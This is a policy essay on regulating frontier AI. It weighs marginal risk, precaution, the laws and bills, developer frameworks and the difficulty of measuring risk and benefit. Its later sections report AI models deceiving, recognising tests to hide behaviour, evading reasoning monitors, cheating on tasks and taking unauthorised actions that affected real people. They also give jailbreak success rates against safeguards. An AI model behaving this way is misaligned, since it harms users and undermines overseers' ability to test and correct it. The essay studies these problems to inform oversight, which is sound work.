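Marginal risk is the probability of harm with the model minus the probability without it. The case for counting only this risk is that keeping a model off the market achieves little if a would-be attacker can already get the same help from another model. In the example, the added 0.02 percentage points of risk adds $2 billion in expected losses, which leaves $48 billion of the model's benefits. Waiting three more months would yield only $37.5 billion, even if it removed the added risk completely. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied partly on marginal risk.

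The $48 billion is too high, though, because it is the total benefit minus only the added risk. A developer that measures its model's risks relative to rivals' models should have to measure its benefits the same way. If rivals already offer comparable models, users can get most of the $50 billion without this one. Suppose the new model is worth only $1 billion more to them than the best alternative. Then the added benefit is $1 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion, and the regulator should refuse.

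Marginal risk is also an incomplete test, because the regulator still has to decide how much added risk is too much. Under the earlier limit of 1 in 10,000, an added risk of 0.02%, or 2 in 10,000, is twice what the regulator would allow.

Most of the argument is about which baseline to use when measuring the risk a new model adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as a world with only 2023's technology, and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, each new model can look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Developers don't consistently say which baseline they use.

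*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy also covered a rival that was about to pass a danger threshold.

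If each company counts only the risk its model adds to that from rival models, most of the total risk can go uncounted. Suppose one available model creates a 0.4% risk of catastrophe, two similar models create 0.42% and three create 0.44%, because most attackers need only one. If three companies each release a model, each can correctly say that it added only 0.02 percentage points to the risk from the other two. Those shares total 0.06 points, so no company has counted the other 0.38. The first company to release should have counted the full 0.4%, but it could have avoided doing so by pointing to a rival's launch the following week.

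Williams and colleagues compare this to a man who works in five asbestos mines when exposure in any two would give him cancer. Each owner could say the man would have become ill even without working in their mine. Some courts hold all the owners liable in such cases, and an AI regulator could similarly judge comparable models together.

The added risk may not be small either. An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may combine two models with different strengths. Some harms grow with the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice hurts more people even if the first is equally bad. The argument mostly fails for loss of control, because two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping create nearly twice the risk of one. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should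 be at least about a tenth of the total. That is roughly right for loss of control, but not for misuse, where the risks from different models overlap.

The total can rise quickly in what Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom, where one careless company lowers its safeguards and all the others are then allowed to do the same. It can also rise more slowly, as each company makes a small change that looks reasonable by itself. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Comparing a company with its least careful competitor pushes safety down. European railways also compare new systems with existing ones, but their rule pushes safety up because a new system must be at least as safe as the best already running.

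Marginal risk is still worth measuring, since a regulator that ignored it would waste months on models that added no risk. But someone also needs to track the total risk from all models. A public regulator with access to every developer's unreleased models and safeguards could do this, whereas a single developer can't see its rivals' unreleased models or test their safeguards.

### Precaution and the worst case

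Some people would rather not estimate probabilities when the possible loss includes human extinction. They would instead follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Releasing the model now or after three months could lead to a $10 trillion loss, while refusing to release it would forgo at most $50 billion in benefits. A regulator following maximin would therefore refuse, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

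The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense only when the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that nobody could accept. Stephen Gardiner later turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy, and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, you choose between a gamble that gives you either $100 or a bullet and one that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is obviously better.

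Frontier AI seems to meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes and, for some dangers, the one about probabilities. It does not meet the condition about gains. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He also cautions that two earlier applications of the rule, Gardiner's to genetically modified crops and the philosopher Jon Elster's to nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

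Refusing a model can also have a terrible worst case, because the model might have helped to stop a pandemic. Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions of precaution are paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Maximin even favours release once rivals have released comparable models. The catastrophe could then happen whatever the regulator does, so the worst outcome of refusing is a $10 trillion loss with none of the model's benefits.

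Economists often object that maximin requires infinite fear of loss. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, rejects this criticism because someone who knows nothing about the odds has no known probability to overreact to. He still calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but finds it attractive in a few situations, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

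Sunstein had earlier defended a milder rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which argued for precautions against catastrophe partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is. Politicians also tend to delay when the costs of acting come now and the benefits come much later. Both problems are likely with AI. A company can show Congress the revenue it lost this quarter because of a delay, but nobody can show the disaster that the delay prevented.

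In his 2024 essay, Sunstein suggests comparing how bad the worst case is with how much people would give up to avoid it, even if nobody can attach a probability to either. In the example, refusing the model permanently costs $50 billion in the first year, plus whatever it would have earned later. Requiring three months of safety work costs $12.5 billion, or one eight-hundredth of the possible loss. That makes a limited delay much easier to defend than a ban. The regulator must still know that the work will make a catastrophe less likely, but it can learn this from tests before and after, without settling whether the original risk was 0.4%.

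## Which test the laws and proposals for frontier AI apply

Existing frontier-AI laws leave developers to decide how much risk is too much. The bills before Congress would give more of that decision to auditors and officials. Most of these laws and bills focus on risk, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act is unusual in expressly weighing a model's benefits.

| Instrument | Test | Who applies it | Do benefits count? |
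|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks must be "acceptable", judged by tiers the provider defines | The provider, which reports its reasons to the EU's AI Office | Not among the listed criteria |
| California's SB 53 | None set; the developer must publish a framework and follow it | The developer | If the developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California's | The developer | If the developer chooses |
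| Executive Order 14409 | A classified threshold of cyber capability, which triggers a voluntary review | The director of the NSA | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July), audits | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed auditor | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (July), emergency stop | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | No |
| FRONTIER Act (November), corrective orders | A problem that needs correcting, short of an emergency | The Office of AI Security | Only if the July audit test governs these orders |
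| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards that the government writes, with a power to block dangerous models | CAISI | Depends on the standards |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the European rules, warns that governments still disagree on key definitions and that such details have often held up legislation. These definitions also affect which models a developer could release.

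### The European Code: acceptable risk, plus a margin

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks that could harm the public on a large scale. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

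For each risk, the provider defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider then explains why the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in testing and for abilities that emerge later. It may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

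Suppose a provider sets a biological tier at 60% on a set of laboratory problems, and its model scores 55%. If the provider thinks better prompting could add ten points, it should apply the margin and treat the model as having reached the tier.

The Code does not set the level of acceptable risk, so a cautious provider and a reckless one could reach opposite decisions about similar models. But each would have to give the AI Office a detailed justification for its decision and describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification.

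The Code also lets a provider do less work on a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full process with acceptable results, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. This is a better baseline than the one in the usual marginal-risk argument, where a company can compare its model with its least careful rival's.

### California and New York: keep your own promises

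SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Because the thresholds apply to each incident separately, twenty attacks that each killed 40 people would not qualify.

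This definition determines which dangers a large developer must address in its framework, but does not limit how much danger the developer may create. A company that honestly estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe could release its model without breaking SB 53, as long as its framework allowed the release.

The law does make the framework binding. If a company has promised not to release a model above some capability threshold without certain safeguards, releasing one without them is a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

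SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. When the act takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework.

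American courts have usually understood "unreasonable risk" as a balance of risks against benefits. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In the earlier example of a $50 billion model, three months of safety work cost less than the losses it avoided, so by Hand's reasoning releasing the model without that work would be unreasonable. Developers could fairly object that they would have to guess where a court would strike the balance.

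According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a standard lawyers call a duty of care. The Secretary could ask for this proof before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence case normally comes afterwards. The draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

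### What the FRONTIER Act puts on the scales

The July FRONTIER Act's test for the largest developers depends on benefits as well as risks, although the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) described the act as a "risk-based framework". Auditors must consider "the probability and magnitude" of a model's benefits and of its catastrophic risks, so the test is close to the rule that benefits must exceed expected losses.

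The comparison is lopsided because it weighs every kind of benefit against catastrophic harms alone. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but cause $40 billion in expected losses from catastrophe and $15 billion in losses from ordinary fraud. Society would be $5 billion worse off, but the model would pass unless the auditor subtracted the fraud losses from the benefits.

A release also passes the test if it does more good than harm, even when a safer alternative would be better. In the $50 billion example, waiting three months was the better choice, but immediate release still had a positive net value, so the auditor would have to find it acceptable. The bill directs auditors to recommend the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, so the auditor would have none to recommend. A reasonable-care rule would require the developer to do the three months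 of work before release.

The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. But the weapons clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text covers only "assistance that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available, in which case only the first company to release a dangerous ability would have created a catastrophic risk. Adding the same phrase about foundation models to the weapons clause would rule out this argument.

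Auditors may also give benefits less weight than the definition suggests. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to fall short, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. An auditor would face no similar penalty for exaggerating a risk. In the July version, an auditor that was too strict could lose its client. If the November version keeps the revocation rule, having the government assign evaluators would remove that restraint on strictness as well as the temptation to be lenient.

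### What officials need to show before they intervene

Executive Order 14409 has a threshold for starting a review but no standard for ending one, which leaves officials and developers to negotiate in private over what would make a model fit for release.

The July FRONTIER Act has a clearer rule for emergencies. The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". But the bill sets no minimum probability, so the Secretary and a developer could agree that a model had a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether the risk was material.

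The Secretary does not have to consider benefits but can preserve some of them by limiting an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or to the time when particular safeguards are missing. For example, the Secretary could let hospitals keep using a model while blocking it from running unsupervised on the open internet. An order must also state the conditions for lifting it. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists fines of up to $10 million a day for violations.

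The November revision adds corrective orders, which need a different test from the July audit test. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion and has a flaw that adds $100 million in expected losses but would cost $1 million to repair. The audit test would not require the repair, because the model's benefits easily outweigh its risk. The flaw is not an emergency either. A corrective order should depend on whether the repair is worth its cost, so Congress should tie these orders to reasonable care instead of reusing the audit definition.

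The SAFE AI Act would rely more on standards that officials write after it passes. Its evaluators would test models before any internal use and would often find dangers at that stage, when a power to stop only imminent catastrophes would be hard to use. A power to stop any model that failed a safety standard would be much easier to use, but it would work almost like an approval rule. The drafters need to choose between these powers explicitly, because a court may not accept that Congress left the choice to CAISI.

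Two other bills apply very different tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order an emergency shutdown, but two supporters cited by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describe its trigger differently. One says the power would apply "when a serious incident occurs", and the other says it would apply when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Waiting for an incident might be too late to stop an engineered pathogen. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Officials would not have to estimate each model's risk under a ban, but they would still have to decide which models counted as superintelligent.

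### The developers' own rules

California enforces whatever large developers promise in their frameworks, and New York soon will, so these frameworks are in practice part of the law. None of the three leading frameworks sets an overall numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Before release, a model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development too. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

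The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It presents benefits as the reason for building the models but contains no instruction for staff to weigh them against the danger. OpenAI has since added to these rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

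Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to reporting regularly on the overall risk from its models. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

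Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This in effect counts Anthropic's own presence at the frontier as a benefit. The argument may be correct, but a company is badly placed to judge how much the world would lose if it fell behind, so an outside reviewer should at least check the argument.

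The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company governance body must find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels. DeepMind says in the framework that adopting it may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols, which could excuse more than OpenAI's narrower clause does. DeepMind has also been the most open about the trade-off. When it introduced the framework in 2024, it wrote about weighing overall risks and benefits, and warned that stricter security could slow innovation and reduce access.

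### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

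These failures concerned how the model behaved, but the main thresholds in the 2025 framework concern what a model can do. A regulator that looked only at capability might have let GPT-6.1 Astra through. Executive Order 14409's threshold, for instance, would test whether the model was good at hacking but not whether it was likely to hack something without permission.

In the reported explanation, Jain also compared the model with a standard rather than weighing the benefits of releasing it. Users probably lost little from the decision, because they could keep using earlier models and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The benefits would have been harder to leave out if the delay had been longer or the model could have done something no other model could.

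The case is decent evidence that a company will sometimes hold itself to an expensive rule, but weaker evidence that companies can do without a regulator. OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and it both wrote the standard and decided whether the model had met it.

### Should a regulator count benefits at all?

People who want a regulator to consider only risk can point out that developers are already powerful advocates for the benefits, because they earn money from useful models and will press hard to release them. The people whom an engineered epidemic would kill have no similar representative, so the regulator should speak for them. Its staff may also be poor judges of a model's value to schools or drug companies.

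Counting benefits also rewards optimistic forecasts. A developer that persuades the regulator that the $50 billion model is worth $500 billion raises its break-even risk from 0.5% to 5%. Frontier developers routinely talk about curing diseases and transforming the economy, so they could easily produce high estimates.

A risk limit that ignores benefits may be overridden when it prohibits a popular product. In American food law, the Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibits food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk, and does not allow the regulator to consider benefits. In 1977, after saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, the FDA proposed to ban it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. Congress blocked the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded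 that the way saccharin caused tumours in rats did not apply to humans.

Market returns also leave out some benefits, because a developer collects little of the value of a discovery that others build on. Whoever sets the limit has to consider benefits too, because people would not accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster from a technology that had none.

US chemicals law offers a workable compromise. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk, but the agency had to weigh costs and choose the least burdensome remedy. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not properly compared it with less burdensome options. In 2016 Congress divided the decision in two. The EPA now decides, without considering costs,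 whether a risk is unreasonable. It then considers costs and the chemical's benefits when it chooses how to address the risk. In 2024 it banned the remaining imports and uses of chrysotile asbestos.

For frontier AI, this would mean that a developer could not cite a promised cancer drug to argue that a biological danger was acceptable. The regulator would consider the drug when choosing between a three-month delay, a release limited to research hospitals and a complete refusal. This seems better than either extreme, because large promised benefits could change the remedy without excusing the danger. It would still need some exception for a model that the country urgently needed, and Congress should require officials to justify any exception publicly and set an end date for it.

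The first decision should still count one kind of benefit, the harm that a model prevents. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers break into a hospital, but it can also help the hospital fix the flaws first. A regulator that counted only the attacks the model made possible would overestimate the risk. The export controls of June 2026 had this problem, because they also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that Anthropic had chosen to use it to defend computer networks.

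## Can the risks and benefits be measured well enough?

The $50 billion model in the earlier example came with a ready-made 0.4% chance of catastrophe. A real regulator would have to build that figure out of several others. Take the danger that someone uses a model to start an epidemic. The regulator would need to estimate:

1. how much the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success, say from almost nothing to 1 in 1,000
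2. how many people would seriously try in a year, say 40
3. what share of them would get past the model's safeguards, say 10%
4. how much harm a success would do, say $10 trillion
5. what users would lose if the regulator made them wait.

Multiplying the first three numbers gives 0.4%, and multiplying by the fourth gives an expected loss of $40 billion. Suppose experts could be wrong about each of the four by a factor of three in either direction. If their errors are independent, some will cancel, but the expected loss is still uncertain by a factor of about nine each way, which puts it anywhere from $4 billion to $360 billion. The model's $50 billion benefit falls within that range, so the calculation does not settle whether to release it.

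The steps are similar for a model that misbehaves on its own. The regulator would replace the number of attackers with the number of tasks the model does and the share of those tasks in which it breaks the rules.

### What testers can measure directly

Capability is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because a tester can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses models in five areas: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

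Even capability scores can mislead. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking puzzles and checked every log for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved 26.1% without cheating. Real targets, such as a hospital's network, have no published solution, so a regulator who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated the models' hacking skill by more than half.

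Testers can also underrate a model if they don't find the instructions and tools that bring out its best work, or if it holds back on purpose. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Asking experts for the rest

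No test can count the people who would like to start an epidemic, so researchers ask experts to guess the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. In results published in July 2025, the median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders as well, it fell to about 0.4%.

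A regulator could use numbers like these. An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, or about $16 billion at the value US agencies put on preventing a death. But the median specialist did not expect AI to reach that level of capability until after 2030, and later tests found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Specialists who underestimated the models may also have been wrong about what attackers would do with them.

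SaferAI, a French non-profit, asks experts for narrower estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and split each into steps, such as entering a network and then moving through it. Experts estimated how an AI model with a given score on hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, their chance of success and the damage. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to get a spread of outcomes. They found that AI helped attackers across the attack models but warned that the estimates were very uncertain. For now, the method may be most useful for locating disagreements. If two experts differ only over how many criminals would take up a new tool, a regulator can study that question next.

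Experts differ most about the largest harms. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median top forecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term predictions could be checked, and the institute found that people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried they were. A regulator therefore can't use past accuracy to decide which side to believe.

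### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Developers mostly describe their risks in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends this rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that known misbehaviour should do little harm, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

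METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

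This "low risk" verdict is less reassuring than it sounds, because limited capability protects the public only until a more capable model arrives. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it did neither.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May about whether AI could automate research and development. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but criticised the small staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

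More access to company data helps, but only partly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with legal access could read that evidence without publishing it. But even with access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

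Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the current enthusiasm for auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence first, and to publish enough of it for other scientists to judge their work. If she is right, a law that requires annual audits will achieve little in its first years unless it also funds experiments.

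### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the technical report published with the model in November 2026, described more signs that the model knew when OpenAI was testing it. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR (2026) had raised the same worry in March about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

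Suppose a model never cheats on tasks it recognises as tests but cheats on 5% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 96%, they will measure 0.2% and may announce a fivefold improvement, even though the model still cheats on 5% of users' tasks.

Testers can make this harder for the model by replaying real jobs instead of inventing them. Asking the model is less useful, because AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

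### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to let people compare models on the same tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

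A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers can't easily train on them. A regulator could reasonably inspect the worst performers first, and ask Google to explain the result before a hospital lets Gemini 3.8 Flash work with its files.

Small differences between scores mean much less. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The models' ranking also depends on the hazard tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but a regulator relying on its rankings would have to keep in mind that it also sells private evaluations to developers.

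The rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because they depend heavily on the tasks and instructions. AISI ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from 9.1% to 14.1% for four of the models. In Kouremetis's study, the average fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when he gave stricter instructions. In another AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The testers had also given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, conditions that most users would never encounter.

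Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour. Research that Anthropic published in August gives this some support: models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high score for cheating is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety, since the model may have recognised the test or may cheat rarely but disastrously.

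Gray Swan also tests safeguards, and found that a single attempt to get forbidden help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 77% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once. The real chance could be higher because attackers learn from failure, or lower because OpenAI can ban them. An attacker who gets one forbidden answer also still doesn't have a weapon. The test helps with the third number on the regulator's list but is little help with the others.

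### Benefits are easier to measure one use at a time

Some benefits of AI are better supported by evidence than any of these risks. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet that readings with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

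The trial randomly assigned women to screening with AI or to the screening hospitals already use. A health regulator could estimate from the results that delaying the AI would leave about 67 more of every thousand cancers undetected at screening. The regulator would need longer studies to know how many deaths would result.

Studies of general models at work are less consistent. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that they resolved about 15% more problems an hour after their company introduced an AI assistant. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them 20% faster. Both results can be right, because the workers, tasks and tools differed. Today's tools are much better, but METR had trouble repeating its trial because many programmers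 no longer wanted to work without AI.

Faster work may also not show up in the wider economy. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in the first two years.

Another method is to ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up AI. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson found that Americans who used generative AI in 2024 would want an average of $98 to go without it for a month. They estimated its value to users at $97 billion a year, or about $24 billion for three months. But a regulator that delays one model leaves people with the previous ones. If the new model were 10% more valuable to users than those, the three-month delay would cost them about $2.4 billion. This estimate excludes discoveries and most of what businesses gain.

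Discoveries are the hardest benefit to estimate, because a single successful drug could be worth more than years of time saved on email, and nobody can predict which model will help find it. People also find many uses for a model only after its release. Instead of trying to forecast these benefits, a regulator would do better to ask the developer which valuable tasks the new model can do that the old one can't, and test a few of them. If the evidence for one use were as strong as the evidence for breast screening, the regulator could allow that use early while it examined the rest.

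### Capability triggers

Because the full calculation is so uncertain, most practical proposals require only part of it. Capability triggers, like the thresholds in the developers' frameworks, need only the first number on the regulator's list, because they require safeguards no matter how likely misuse is.

Measurement becomes difficult near a threshold. In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought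 the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

No one can measure research speed well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A regulator should treat a trigger as crossed once the plausible range includes it, unless the developer can show that it hasn't been. This would sometimes burden the developer of a harmless model, who could reduce that burden by measuring better.

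### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that its model is safe. The people with the most evidence have to make the argument, and critics can focus on its weakest claim. Safety cases can also be combined with capability thresholds. As Bowman and colleagues explain, Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a written safety case once a model passed a certain capability threshold.

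A long safety case can still be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but a public inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved.

Another weakness of an AI safety case is that several of its claims can fail together. Anthropic's report lists test awareness among its limitations. A model that recognises tests could hide both its abilities and its misalignment, so two apparently separate reasons for confidence would fail at once.

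The developer must also face some consequence if the argument fails. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has dropped its own promise to pause, and that Dario Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility. A regulator could impose a consequence by refusing to allow the release.

### Staged release with monitoring

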